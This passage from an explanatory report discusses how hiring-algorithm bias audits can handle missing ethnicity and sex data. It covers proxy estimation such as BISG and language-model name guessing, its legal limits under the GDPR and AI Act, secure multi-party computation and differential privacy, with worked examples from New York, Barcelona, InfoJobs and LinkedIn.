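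An employer can narrow the range without learning the unknown applicants' ethnicity, because it knows which of them passed. If 18 of the 40 passed, at most 22 of those rejected could belong to the group, so the group's lowest possible pass rate is 45 ÷ 122. For this reason, the researchers recommend that auditors publish results for the unknown applicants.

| Assumption about the 40 unknown applicants | Lowest ratio | Highest ratio |
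|---|---|---|
| All could belong to the group; results unknown | 0.64 | 1.21 |
| 10 belong to the group; results unknown | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Any could belong to the group; 18 of the 40 passed | 0.74 | 1.07 |

All three ranges are illustrations rather than strict limits, because they hold the most successful group's rate at 0.5 even though some of the unknown applicants could belong to that group. If that group also had 100 known applicants and included all 18 unknown applicants who passed, its rate would rise to 0.58. If the 22 unknown applicants who were rejected all belonged to the other group, the ratio would again be 0.64.

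Across the published audits, 70% of the impact ratios had a lower limit below 0.8 if all the applicants whose group was unknown could belong to one group. The figure fell to 28% if they had the same mix of groups as the other applicants. These percentages show how often the published data cannot rule out a failure of the four-fifths rule, not how many tools fail it, and they include ratios that were already below 0.8. The researchers preferred the extreme assumption because it required the fewest guesses, and because earlier work suggested that people who do not answer differ from those who do.

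### Why answers are missing and when that matters

Some applicants may skip the voluntary form because they are in a hurry or fear that the recruiter will see it. Others find no category that fits them. The EEO-1 categories count a person of Iranian origin as white, and the city's examples have no category for non-binary applicants. Sometimes the applicant was never asked, or the employer did not pass the answers to the vendor that arranged the audit.

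Missing answers distort the ratio when the members of a group who answer the question pass at a different rate from those who skip it. If people within each group skip it at random, the audit has fewer people to count, but the ratio will be about right even if one group skips the question far more often than another.

Suppose 200 Black applicants apply and half of them state their race. The tool passes 45 of those who do and 25 of those who do not, so the true selection rate is 35%, but the audit reports 45%. If all white applicants state their race and 50% of them pass, the published ratio of Black to white selection rates is 0.90, while the true ratio is 0.70. The tool could pass fewer of the applicants who do not state their race even if it never receives the answers. People who skip an optional question about race may also skip an optional list of skills, and the tool may give lower scores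 to applications without one.

Companies had trouble obtaining this information well before the New York law. For *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (2021), McKane Andrus, Elena Spitzer and colleagues interviewed 38 people who worked on or near algorithmic fairness. Some had no access to any personal data, while others worked under laws that required them to collect demographic data and test for discrimination. The interviews also raised questions that asking people for more information would not settle, such as which categories to use and what counts as meaningful consent. Andrus and colleagues asked what a company should do about bias when it ought not to have the data, rather than concluding that companies should simply collect more.

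American hiring was one of the fields with more demographic data, because federal guidelines direct employers to keep records of applicants' sex and race. Audits under New York City's Local Law 144 depend on those records, but the law does not require employers to create them. If the EEOC repeals the federal requirement, more employers may stop asking applicants for this information and use test data for audits instead.

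### Barcelona's public employment service

A public employment service can hold declared data on far more people than most employers do. Barcelona Activa, the city's economic development agency, matches registered job seekers with vacancies. Its analysts search for candidates on a commercial platform, TalentClue, and send shortlists to employers. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) reports an audit of this process by the firm Eticas. The audit covers about 497,000 entries from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy.

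The records included age, country of origin and declared sex, with a non-binary or other option. The age data allowed comparisons that the New York law does not require. Country of origin is only a rough substitute for ethnicity.

Overall, women and men did about equally well. But among jobs with mid-range salaries, women's shortlisting ratio was 0.786, and women aged 46 to 55 had a ratio of 0.77. Non-binary candidates had a ratio of 0.295 compared with men, though the sample was only 285. The shortlisting gap between women and men narrowed from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. An audit that combined all jobs and years would have missed most of these differences.

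The data included no candidates aged 55 or over, although people of that age made up 15.6% of the city's labour force. The auditors found this gap by comparing the candidates with official labour statistics. Selection rates could not have revealed it, because they cannot be calculated for a group with no candidates. The auditors could not establish the cause from the selection data. Analysts may have filtered candidates by age, which TalentClue allows, but Barcelona Activa kept no record of their search terms. Older people may also have registered less often.

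Sex was missing from 24.0% of the records and country of origin from 14.5%. With complete records, a ratio of 0.786 could easily have been above 0.8. The audit's chi-square test also assumes independent observations, but one person can appear in many entries, which could make some differences look more certain than they are.

The data had larger gaps on candidates' suitability and on the search itself. It contained education levels but not skills, qualifications or work experience, so the auditors could not compare equally suitable women and men. Barcelona Activa did not systematically record whom employers hired, and it kept no record of which profiles TalentClue had left out of the search results. The vendor did not disclose how it matched or ranked candidates. If women were missing from a shortlist, the cause could have been the platform, the analyst's search terms or the analyst's final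 choice. Galdón-Clavell could therefore measure unequal results but often could not attribute them to the software.

### The volunteers behind the pymetrics audit

A vendor can avoid asking applicants about protected attributes by testing its tool on people who have volunteered that information. Pymetrics, an American company that assessed candidates with computer games, did this before releasing each model. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021), by Christo Wilson, Avijit Ghosh and colleagues, describes the process and a 2020 audit of it.

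The company asked a client's successful employees to play the games, then trained a model to recognise people who played like them. It ran the model on a separate set of past players who had stated their sex and ethnicity, and calculated impact ratios. If a ratio was below 0.8, the company changed the model and tested it again.

Researchers from Northeastern University examined Pymetrics's data and its source code, which auditors under Local Law 144 have no right to demand. The researchers found that the company applied the four-fifths test correctly and did not feed players' sex or ethnicity into the hiring model. They did not test whether playing like a successful employee predicts good work. Pymetrics paid for the audit, and several of its employees co-authored the paper.

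Everyone in such a panel has stated their group, so the auditor doesn't have to allow for applicants whose group is unknown. But the volunteers may differ from the people who apply for a particular job. If most of them are recent graduates, their results are weak evidence of how the model will treat applicants for experienced nursing jobs, who are older and more likely to have taken career breaks. The employer may also use a different cut-off from the one tested. A good result on the panel is a reason to release the model, but it cannot replace the selection rates of actual applicants.

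Testing a tool on a panel of volunteers may suit European vendors better than adding a question to an application form. Volunteers who are not applying for a job can refuse without risking their chances of being hired, so their explicit consent is more likely to be valid under the GDPR. With valid consent, the vendor would not have to rely on Article 4a of the AI Act, which bans giving the sensitive data to other parties and would make an outside audit difficult. The vendor could ask volunteers to let an independent auditor see their answers. However, the panel would have to be large, and its members would have to supply whatever the tool reads, such as real CVs for a CV ranker.

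## Estimating group membership from names and addresses

Nearly every application includes a name, and many include an address, so an auditor who cannot ask applicants about their ethnicity or sex can try to estimate it from those details. American lenders and regulators have long done this because US law generally stops lenders from asking for an applicant's race except for mortgages. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) describes how the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used such estimates in a case over car loans that ended in a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank. New York City's enforcement agency does not accept such estimates in its bias audits, and a European employer may need the same legal permission to guess someone's ethnicity as to record it.

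### From a surname and an address to a probability

The standard method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It starts from a table showing what share of the people with each surname belong to each ethnic group, then adjusts those shares for where the person lives. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) sets out the formula, in which r is the group, s the surname and g the area:

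P(r given s and g) = P(r given s) × P(g given r) ÷ the sum of the same product for every group

P(r given s) comes from the surname table. P(g given r) is the share of the group's whole population that lives in the area.

Suppose 70% of people with a certain surname belong to group A and 30% to group B. An applicant with that surname lives in a district that is home to 1% of all A people and 3% of all B people. Multiplying each group's share of the surname by the fraction of the group living in the district gives 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007 for A and 0.3 × 0.03 = 0.009 for B. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.016, gives a 44% probability that the applicant belongs to A and 56% to B, so including the address changes the more likely group from A to B.

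The method assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same group. This assumption fails if the group combines communities with different surnames and different neighbourhoods. For example, the Asian category in US tables includes both Indian and Vietnamese Americans, and people named Patel may live miles from people named Nguyen in the same city.

### Two ways to estimate a disparity

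Once each applicant has a probability for each group, the auditor can assign everyone to their most likely group and calculate selection rates as usual, or split each person between the groups. With splitting, the applicant above would count as 0.44 of an A applicant and 0.56 of a B applicant. If the tool passed them, they would count in the same proportions among those selected.

*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) shows how each approach can mislead. In one example, a lender approves everyone in a rich neighbourhood and nobody in a poor one. The rich neighbourhood has 70 people from group A and 30 from group B, and the poor one has 30 and 70. The true approval rates are therefore 70% for A and 30% for B, a gap of 40 points. An auditor who knows only the addresses and assigns everyone to the likelier group will count everyone in the rich neighbourhood as A and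 everyone in the poor one as B, and report a gap of 100 points. Weighting gives the correct 40, because A and B people from the same neighbourhood are approved at the same rate.

Weighting gives inaccurate estimates when the two groups' pass rates differ within a neighbourhood. This would happen, for example, if a hiring tool passed 80% of A applicants and 60% of B applicants in the rich neighbourhood, and 40% and 20% in the poor one.

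| | Group A | Group B | Gap | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True selection rates | 68% | 32% | 36 points | 0.47 |
| Assigning to the likelier group | 74% | 26% | 48 points | 0.35 |
| Weighting by probability | 60% | 40% | 19 points | 0.68 |

Weighting spreads each neighbourhood's successes evenly over its residents, so it misses the part of the disparity between neighbours. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in about 17 million American mortgage applications, by comparing race estimates based on addresses alone with the race applicants had stated. Assignment overstated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, and weighting understated them. Requiring 90% confidence before assigning anyone a race left 63% of the applicants out of the calculation and made the overstatement worse.

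Assignment can also err in the other direction. Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026), in *ℓBISG*, consider two groups within a single area, where the outcome does not depend on a person's name once their group is known. Wrong assignments then always shrink the gap:

estimated gap = true gap × (1 − share of those labelled A who are B − share of those labelled B who are A)

Suppose a tool passes 46% of applicants in group A and 34% in group B, an impact ratio of 0.74. If 10% of the people labelled A are really B, and 20% of those labelled B are really A, the estimated pass rates are 44.8% and 36.4%. The gap falls from 12 percentage points to 8.4, and the ratio rises to 0.81, just above the four-fifths threshold.

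These errors can be large in real data. *Who Gets Counted?* (Pipal, Wack and Vogel, 2026) examines 19,998 North Carolina voters who had stated their race. In this group, 20% of the white voters and 73% of the Black voters were registered Democrats. Assigning each voter to one racial group understated this gap by 36% to 65%, depending on the tool, and weighting understated it by 58% to 81%.

The main version of a newer method, BIRDiE, came within three percentage points of the true gap, though some variants missed by up to 12. BIRDiE uses the outcome, as well as the name and address, to estimate how likely each person is to belong to each group. It assumes that among people of the same group and area, the outcome does not depend on the name. This is plausible for party registration and for a hiring tool that ignores names, but false for a tool that marks down foreign-sounding names, a kind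 of discrimination an audit should find.

### The most a proxy can reveal

Kallus and colleagues worked out what an auditor can conclude without any such assumption. The auditor has the employer's records, which link names and addresses to the tool's decisions, and the census, which links names and addresses to ethnic groups. Neither dataset links the groups to the decisions.

Suppose 100 applicants share a surname and a district. According to census tables, 60 of them belong to a particular group. The tool selected 50 of the 100. If all 50 belong to the group, the group's selection rate is 50 out of 60, or 83%, and the other applicants' rate is zero. If the tool instead selected all 40 of the other applicants and 10 from the group, the group's rate is 17% and the others' rate is 100%. Both possibilities fit the data equally well, so the gap could be 83 percentage points in either direction.

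For a group that makes up a share p of such a cell, in which the tool selects a share s of everyone, the limits are:

lowest rate = (p + s − 1) ÷ p, or zero if that is negative

highest rate = s ÷ p, or 100% if s is larger than p

The auditor calculates these limits for each cell, meaning each combination of surname and district, and combines them, giving more weight to cells with more members of the group. Better proxies narrow the resulting range, but adding applicants does not. For example, if 95% of the people in a cell belong to the group and the tool selects half of the cell, the group's selection rate there must be between 47% and 53%. Estimates are therefore most informative for groups with distinctive surnames or in segregated cities.

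The impact ratio is also hard to estimate when a tool is very selective. If the tool selects only 5 of the 100 applicants in the first cell, all five could be in the group, or none could. The group's selection rate is therefore between 0% and 8.3%, and the others' rate is between 0% and 12.5%. The possible gap is small in percentage points, but the impact ratio could be almost anything.

Kallus and colleagues calculated ranges for the possible racial disparities in 14,903 mortgage applications, using county and income as proxies for race. Every range included zero, so the data could not show which group did better. Adding income to county barely narrowed the ranges. Surnames might have helped, but the records did not include them. A range that excluded zero would have been strong evidence of a disparity, because it would not have depended on a guess about how outcomes relate to race.

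### How accurate the guesses are

Overall accuracy overstates how well BISG works for minorities. *STRATA* (2025) reports that BISG has an error rate of 15.1% among Florida voters, but most of those voters are white, and many of the errors involve voters who are not. Pipal and colleagues avoided this problem by sampling 5,000 voters from each of the white, Black and Hispanic populations, and nearly 3,000 Asian voters.

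| Tool | All four groups labelled correctly | Black voters labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Census table, surname only | 63% | 17% |
| Census table, surname and neighbourhood | 74% | 63% |
| rethnicity (neural network, full name) | 74% | 72% |
| pyethnicity (neural network, full name) | 79% | 64% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (language model, full name) | 45% | 17% |

The surname table labelled 82% of Black voters as white, because many Black Americans share their surnames with white Americans. An auditor who relied on it would count most Black applicants as white, and the two groups' selection rates would look much closer than they were.

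Claude Haiku 4.5, an older and smaller Anthropic model, did badly in the table because it labelled only half the voters. It labelled 89% of those correctly. On the voters that both it and pyethnicity labelled, pyethnicity was right slightly more often. The names Haiku left out were mostly difficult ones, and they included those of three-quarters of the Black voters. It also answered "unknown" disproportionately often for older Black voters, so the average age gap between the white and Black voters it labelled was six years too large (the true gap was 4.3 years). The same kind of error could mislead an auditor comparing older minority applicants with others.

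Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled more of the voters, 91%, and was right about 79% of those. In *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, Dasanaike (2026) tested six models on samples from Florida and North Carolina with balanced numbers from each group. The best reached 84.7% accuracy, against 68.2% for BISG. But as the North Carolina results show, a tool that labels more individuals correctly does not necessarily estimate the gap between groups well.

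First names indicate sex more reliably than surnames indicate ethnicity, at least for Western names. Pipal and colleagues tested gender tools on 300 political scientists and found that every tool was right about at least 97% of the people it labelled. But for 10,000 Chinese names written in Latin letters, the widely used tool Genderize.io picked the more common sex for only 70% of the names it labelled. *Probing Gender Bias in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) found that Genderize.io and a rival tool disagreed on 13% of Persian names but only 3.5% of English ones.

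Pipal and colleagues also cite a 2023 survey of nearly 20,000 scholars in which the best tool misgendered 43% of Chinese women, and every tool misclassified all 139 non-binary respondents. An employer whose applicants mostly have familiar Western names can therefore estimate the overall impact ratio for women fairly well. The estimate is much less reliable for women from some ethnic minorities, who may face the greatest disadvantage.

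### Countries without ethnic census data

BISG needs a table of surnames by ethnic group and figures for where each group lives. The US Census Bureau's surname table covers only names held by at least 100 people and uses a few broad ethnic categories. Chasalow and colleagues note that such tables rarely exist outside the United States. A country that does not collect ethnicity in its census cannot produce them. A European statistics office could use country of birth instead, but in *Jyske Finans* the Court of Justice refused to equate country of birth with ethnic origin.

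The US census has traditionally counted people of Turkish, Moroccan and Polish origin alike as white, so its name table cannot separate groups that a German or Dutch auditor would want to compare. Tools trained on American names also lose accuracy abroad. Rethnicity labelled 74% of the North Carolina voters correctly but only 56% of the political scientists, who came from many countries. A research assistant had judged the political scientists' race from public profiles.

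Chasalow and colleagues propose replacing the surname table with lists of typical names for each group, which a language model can write. Their program clusters similar surnames, including unlisted ones. It then compares where each cluster is common with where each ethnic group lives to estimate how often members of each group have names in that cluster. The geographic step matters because lists can be misleading. For example, the language model listed "Lee" as an Asian surname, although most Florida voters called Lee are white or Black.

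They report accuracy comparable to BISG's on American voter files, and also tested the method on the 1900 US census and on religious sects in Lebanon's voter registry. The main version still requires data on how the groups are distributed across the country. Another version estimates this from the lists, but only if no member of one group has a name on another group's list and the lists do not over-represent one region. Communities that have intermarried for generations will not meet the first condition. An auditor in France would also struggle to check the results, because that requires a sample of people who have stated their ethnicity.

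### Whether three weak proxies are enough

Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2022) argue in *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes* that an auditor can measure a disparity accurately by having three programs guess each applicant's group, even if the guesses are poor. The auditor counts how often each combination of guesses, such as A, A, B, occurs separately among selected and rejected applicants. If the programs err independently, the auditor can work out from these counts how often each program is wrong and how many applicants belong to each group. The auditor can then correct the selection rates without learning anyone's true group.

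Each program must guess better than chance, and its mistakes must be unrelated to the other programs' mistakes among people of the same group. If both conditions hold and the auditor estimates the error rates perfectly, the corrected disparity is exact. Zhu and colleagues see inaccurate guesses as an advantage because such guesses reveal less about each person.

A test of the method on COMPAS, a dataset about American defendants, used three programs that guessed from names whether a defendant was Black. The programs were right 69% of the time on average. Disparities calculated from the uncorrected guesses were wrong by 41% to 51% of their true size. The better of two corrected versions reduced the error to between 11% and 31%.

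The remaining error probably arises because the programs don't meet the independence condition. All three use the same name, so they could all misclassify a Black defendant called Smith. Pipal and colleagues found that their tools' errors overlapped in this way. On the names that pyethnicity got wrong, the three language models were right about only 11% to 21% of those they labelled. Zhu and colleagues recommend programs trained on different sources of data, but that will not help much if the name is ambiguous.

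### Whether a guess is special category data

Employers that guess ethnicity may still be subject to the legal limits on asking about it. In case C-184/20, decided on 1 August 2022, the Court of Justice considered a Lithuanian law that required the online publication of officials' declarations of interests, including the name of a spouse or partner. Van Bael & Bellis' *CJEU Adopts Broad Interpretation of Special Personal Data* explains that publishing a partner's name counted as processing special category data because the name, though not inherently sensitive, may reveal the official's sexual orientation.

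The ruling covers information someone can reach by an "intellectual operation involving comparison or deduction", as quoted in Addleshaw Goddard's *CJEU issue decision on special category data*. BISG fits that description closely. The law firm Matheson reads the ruling as applying to ethnicity and religion too, in *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"*. The Court went further in *Lindenapotheke* (2024), where it treated orders for pharmacy medicines as health data even though the medicine might be for someone other than the customer. A probable inference can therefore be enough, though the Court has not set a minimum probability.

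Papageorgiou distinguishes the data used to make a guess from the guess itself. A surname in a payroll file is ordinary personal data, but it can become special category data when an auditor uses it to infer ethnicity. Papageorgiou treats the guess as special category data whether or not it is correct, while some scholars would include only reliable inferences. On Papageorgiou's view, an auditor using the weak proxies of Zhu and colleagues must still comply with Article 9 of the GDPR, although those proxies may protect applicants if the data leak. Guessing sex from a first name is easier to justify, because sex is not special category data.

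Article 4a of the AI Act may permit a guess about ethnicity, but only if it is strictly necessary to detect or correct bias. Papageorgiou analysed this strict necessity test in the Act's earlier provision by comparing guesses with applicants' own answers. Guessing involves more data and denies applicants control over how others classify them. But a thief who steals a list of surnames still has to infer the ethnicities, whereas a list of declared answers can be misused immediately. Declared answers are usually more accurate, and an employer cannot justify a worse method just because it is cheaper.

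An employer that can lawfully ask applicants about their group membership therefore has a weak case for guessing it. The case seems stronger in Denmark, where asking is illegal, but a court might well find that inferring ethnicity is illegal too, because the Danish Act also forbids employers to obtain information about ethnic origin.

### The Information Commissioner's 2024 audits

Between August 2023 and May 2024, the ICO audited developers and providers of AI recruitment tools with their consent, according to BCLP's *AI Tools in Recruitment* (2024). Some providers were using inferred data to check their tools for bias. According to the ICO, as quoted in Cloisters' *Nine takeaways for employment lawyers from the ICO’s recent audit outcomes report*, they usually predicted gender and ethnicity from a person's name, sometimes using other parts of the profile, and added the result to the information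 they already held.

Simmons & Simmons' *AI in recruitment* reports that the ICO considered these inferences inadequate for monitoring bias, because the data must be accurate enough for that purpose. The ICO also objected that providers often made them without a lawful basis or the candidates' knowledge. One provider could describe its accuracy only as "at least better than random", which the ICO did not accept as evidence of fair processing. Other tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected attributes, so a guess stored in a candidate's profile for an audit could later be used to exclude that candidate.

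The ICO (2024) instructed the providers to collect accurate information directly from candidates. This is workable in Great Britain, but not for ethnicity data in Denmark. UK law does allow some inference of group membership, as Northern Ireland's residuary method shows.

### The Platform Work Directive

The EU has banned digital labour platforms, such as Uber and Deliveroo, from making many of these inferences. Article 7 of the Platform Work Directive (Directive 2024/2831) forbids them to use automated monitoring or decision-making systems to infer a worker's racial or ethnic origin, migration status, political opinions, beliefs, disability, health, emotional state, trade union membership, sex life or sexual orientation. The ban applies from the start of recruitment, so it also protects people applying to become couriers. It does not cover an ordinary employer's CV-ranking tool, and its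 list omits sex and age.

Article 7 makes no exception for audits, yet Article 10 requires platforms to evaluate, at least every two years, how decisions made or supported by their automated systems affect workers and their equal treatment. A platform that wanted to estimate selection rates by ethnicity could argue that separate audit software falls outside the ban because it neither monitors workers nor supports decisions about them. It could also rely on Article 4a of the AI Act, but a court might give priority to the directive's more specific rule.

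Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and in early December it was not yet clear how many had done so. If a state is late, a courier generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private platform. The GDPR's limits on special category data apply regardless.

### Whether aggregate estimates harm anyone

BISG involves personal data even if the auditor wants only group totals, because it calculates a probability for each applicant before the auditor adds them up. This is true even if the auditor deletes the probabilities immediately afterwards and nobody uses them to make a decision about an individual. Papageorgiou acknowledges that the link to a person is open to dispute if the auditor produces only a figure for the whole dataset, such as the percentage of applicants who are women, and no estimates for individuals.

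An auditor could avoid guessing each applicant's group by counting how many applicants from each district the tool passed and combining those counts with census figures. But district totals are consistent with a wide range of selection rates for each group, as the mortgage example showed. The usual way to get a single figure is to assume something about how applicants' outcomes relate to their group, but the auditor cannot use the records to check that assumption.

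Keeping only totals removes much of the risk that someone will misuse the guesses. LinkedIn goes further and makes such estimates under encryption, so nobody sees the result for an individual member. Neither precaution prevents harm from a wrong total. If an employer sees an estimated ratio of 0.81 when the true ratio is 0.74, it may keep a rule that disadvantages a minority, cite the estimate in its defence, and continue to exclude applicants wrongly.

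## Computing group results without revealing anyone's answers

Applicants' own answers give more accurate selection rates than guesses based on their names, but many applicants would rather not share them with an employer. Secure multi-party computation is a cryptographic method that lets several parties compute a joint result without seeing each other's data. The employer could supply its hiring decisions and an outside body could supply the applicants' ethnicity, and both would learn only how many people in each group applied and how many passed. He et al. developed this idea into a full procedure for hiring and tested parts of it on a large recruitment platform.

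### Splitting each answer in two

The procedure relies on a trusted third party, independent of the employer, which collects or holds applicants' protected attributes for an audit. Once applicants know the result of their application, a link takes them from the recruitment site to the third party's page, where they can give details such as their ethnicity or decline to. The link carries a code instead of a name so that the two organisations can match their records later.

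The third party's program turns the answer into a number, say 2 for a particular ethnic group. It then picks a random number, say 57, and makes two shares. The employer gets 2 + 57 = 59, the third party keeps −57, and the program deletes the original answer. The two shares add up to 2, but neither reveals anything alone, because any other answer could also have produced 59 with a different random number. Real systems draw the random numbers from a far larger range.

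The program also creates shares for people who decline to answer. It records their answer as −1, so if the random number is 60, the employer again receives 59. The employer therefore cannot tell who answered, and applicants need not worry that a refusal will count against them.

To count the members of group 2, the two computers exchange further masked numbers and test whether each hidden answer equals 2. The test produces a 1 for yes or a 0 for no, which is again split into two shares. With three applicants, the shares might look like this:

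| | Employer's share | Third party's share | Hidden value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First applicant | 31 | −30 | 1 |
| Second applicant | −12 | 12 | 0 |
| Third applicant | 8 | −7 | 1 |
| Total | 27 | −25 | 2 |

Each side adds up its own column, and they combine only the totals. Both then know that two of the three applicants belong to the group, but not which two. To find the selection rate, the program also multiplies each hidden value by the applicant's result (1 for selected, 0 for rejected) and adds up the products. Dividing this total by the number of group members gives the share of the group that the tool selected. The same method works for combinations such as women from an ethnic minority.

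### What the two sides have to be trusted with

The answers stay private only if both sides follow the protocol and do not collude. If the employer obtained the third party's shares, it could add each pair, such as 59 and −57, and recover every answer. An employer could also cheat without help by entering a 1 for a single applicant and a 0 for everyone else, which would make the "group total" reveal that person's ethnicity. More computationally intensive forms of the cryptography can detect a party that departs from the agreed calculation, but they cannot verify that the hiring results it enters are true.

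Applicants also have to trust the third party itself, because its program briefly sees each answer before splitting it. Splitting the answer in the applicant's browser would avoid this.

### The InfoJobs trial

InfoJobs, a Spanish recruitment platform whose staff co-wrote the paper, built the computation into its systems. The trial covered 1,778,532 applications from 687,638 candidates for 8,429 job offers, and took about 46 minutes. In a separate test on invented data, the encrypted calculation differed from an unencrypted one by about a billionth on average, so the cryptography adds practically no error.

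The trial used only age and gender, which candidates had already given the platform, and did not ask applicants about ethnicity, religion or disability. InfoJobs simulated the third party by keeping the second set of shares in a separate encrypted dataset. The trial is good evidence that the computation can run on a large platform's real data, but it did not test whether applicants would answer questions about protected attributes or whether an independent body could do its half of the computation.

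The age groups also limited what the trial could find. InfoJobs divided candidates into three groups, under 27, 27 to 37 and over 37, based on the ages of its users. A tool that rejected most people over 55 but favoured those around 40 could appear to treat the over-37 group fairly.

A dashboard showed the results for each job offer, job title and company, and for the whole platform. In one example, women made up 39.39% of the candidates for a job, compared with 35.09% for similar job titles and 43.30% across the platform. Whether 39.39% is good depends on which comparison the recruiter chooses. Staff found such figures harder to interpret than to calculate, and the dashboard was of limited use for automatic warnings because suitable thresholds were hard to set.

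WIDE+'s *Designing a responsible AI assisted hiring pipeline* (2025) calls the results highly encouraging. *Just Hiring!*, a toolkit for HR professionals from the same research project, describes the protocol as "effective and GDPR-compliant". The trial did not establish GDPR compliance, because it collected no special category data and so did not test whether applicants' consent would be valid.

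### What forty answers can establish

The InfoJobs data contain about 211 applications per job offer. If one applicant in five gave their data, an auditor would have about 42 answers for a typical job, divided among all the groups. He and colleagues therefore recommend publishing a margin of error with each result. For a selection rate p based on n people, they suggest this 95% interval:

p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

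If 12 of 40 donors from a group passed, the rate is 30% and the interval runs from about 16% to 44%. If 40% of a second group of 40 passed, the impact ratio would be 0.75, but the true gap could plausibly range from 31 percentage points in the second group's favour to 11 points in the first group's. Estimating a 30% rate to within three percentage points would take about 900 donors from that group.

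The formula fails for very small groups. If none of five donors passed, it gives a rate of 0% with no margin of error. A better formula, the Wilson interval, gives a range from 0% to 43%.

Combining many job offers produces a larger sample but can hide individual employers' results, as pooling does in New York's audits. The protocol can therefore report two averages, one that weights applicants equally and one that weights employers equally. A large difference between them is a reason to look at the employers separately.

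### How the result affects who answers

Asking applicants after the decision makes their consent more likely to be valid, but the decision may affect whether they answer, as He and colleagues acknowledge. This effect can distort the impact ratio even if women and men respond to rejection in the same way.

In the earlier example, the tool that penalises career gaps passes 340 of 1,000 women and 460 of 1,000 men, a ratio of 0.74. Half of the successful applicants then give their data, but only a quarter of the rejected ones do.

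| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Donors who passed | 170 | 230 |
| Donors who were rejected | 165 | 135 |
| Selection rate among donors | 51% | 63% |
| True selection rate | 34% | 46% |

The ratio among donors is 0.81, so the tool now appears to meet the four-fifths rule. More donors would not fix the error, because it comes from who answers.

The program can correct this error without revealing any answers. The employer knows how many people passed and failed overall, so the program can count each successful donor twice and each rejected donor four times, which restores the true rates. But this correction assumes that rejected women and rejected men are equally likely to answer. If rejected women are more reluctant, it will undercount the women the tool rejected, and the data won't reveal the undercount. The auditor can then give only a range, as with the unknown applicants in New York's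 audits, and with few donors that range may be too wide to be useful.

### Whether job seekers would take part

For *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data*, He, Jahangirirad and colleagues (2026) surveyed 833 job seekers in European countries covered by the GDPR and analysed 795 of the responses. They recruited participants through Prolific, a paid survey platform, and added 300 non-white participants because the first group was mostly white.

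Participants first read an illustrated explanation of the scheme and had to answer three questions about it correctly. Then, five times, they chose one of two versions of the scheme or neither. The versions differed in seven features, including payment, who stored the data and what it was for. Finally, participants ranked the seven features and rated each option. The table gives average ratings from 0 (least acceptable) to 100 (most acceptable).

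| Feature | Option | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Outside body storing the data | Research centre | 77 |
| | Non-profit organisation | 73 |
| | Specialised commercial company | 57 |
| Payment | None | 40 |
| | $1 gift card | 59 |
| | $5 gift card | 80 |
| Protection | Anonymisation and encryption | 76 |
| | The same, with storage split between parties | 86 |
| Who monitors fairness | Auditors and regulators | 74 |
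| | Companies that develop hiring systems | 64 |

Participants put payment last when they ranked the features directly, but it influenced their choices between complete schemes more than any other feature. They also preferred schemes that collected more information. Requests for demographic data, hiring decisions and qualifications scored 75, compared with 67 for demographic data alone. The researchers suggest that people saw more clearly how the fuller data would help.

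Non-white participants were somewhat more willing than white participants to accept weaker protection and commercial companies. This is mildly encouraging for audits by ethnicity, which need enough answers from minorities. But a rating of 77 does not mean that 77% of applicants would take part. The participants had already agreed to a paid survey, had studied the scheme and were not reacting to a real rejection. Only 18% were 45 or older, so the survey is also weak evidence about older applicants.

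Payment could bring in more donors, but it creates a legal difficulty because the GDPR requires consent to be freely given. A $5 gift card seems unlikely to coerce most people, though it may matter more to someone out of work. It may also change who answers. Participants under 45 rated the $5 card higher than older participants did, and men rated it higher than other participants did.

### Adding noise to protect individuals

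Exact group totals can still reveal one person's answer. If a dashboard counts 12 disabled applicants on Monday and 13 on Tuesday, and only one new person has reached the third party's page in between, the employer can work out that this person is disabled. Secure computation does not prevent this, because the employer is entitled to see both totals.

Differential privacy adds random noise so that a published result depends very little on any one person's data. A number called epsilon (ε) sets how strong the protection is. Changing one person's data can make any given result at most e^ε times as likely. That factor is about 1.6 at ε = 0.5 and about 90 at ε = 4.5, so the protection is much weaker at the higher value.

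The standard method for counts has an average error of 1 ÷ ε people, or two people at ε = 0.5. If 12 of 40 donors passed, the published count might be 10 or 14, which would put the selection rate at 25% or 35%. That is tolerable for one report. But each new report reveals a little more about the donors, so to keep the same overall protection, a dashboard that publishes daily for 30 days has to divide ε among 30 results. Under the simplest accounting rule, the average error in each count rises to 60 people, which is more than the 40 donors being counted.

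Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, cited by He, Jahangirirad and colleagues, found that fairness measures were reliable at an ε of about 0.5 with 1,000 people, and at about 0.05 with more than 5,000. A large platform can reach that many people for common groups, but an employer filling one vacancy cannot. He and colleagues therefore chose to compute exact totals, which requires a minimum group size and limits on how often the employer can request results.

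### LinkedIn's encrypted estimates

LinkedIn uses both encryption and noise, but it starts from estimates of ethnicity. Only about 6% of its US members have stated their race or ethnicity in its voluntary survey. The company considered correcting the survey for differences between members who answered and those who did not, but did not find the results reliable enough, Badrinarayanan, Jain and colleagues (2024) explain in *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S*. It instead estimates members' race or ethnicity from their surnames and postcodes, and members can opt out.

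Osoba, He and colleagues (2026), in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*, describe the system now in use. One LinkedIn team prepares the ethnicity data, and the team responsible for the product under test holds its scores and results. The calculation has four steps:

1. The first team's program calculates six probabilities for each member, one per ethnic category, and combines them with the survey answers. It first replaces about 5% of those answers with a random wrong category, which corresponds to ε = 4.5.
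2. Both teams encrypt the member numbers with their own secret keys. The outcome is the same whichever key comes first, so they can match records without showing each other their lists.
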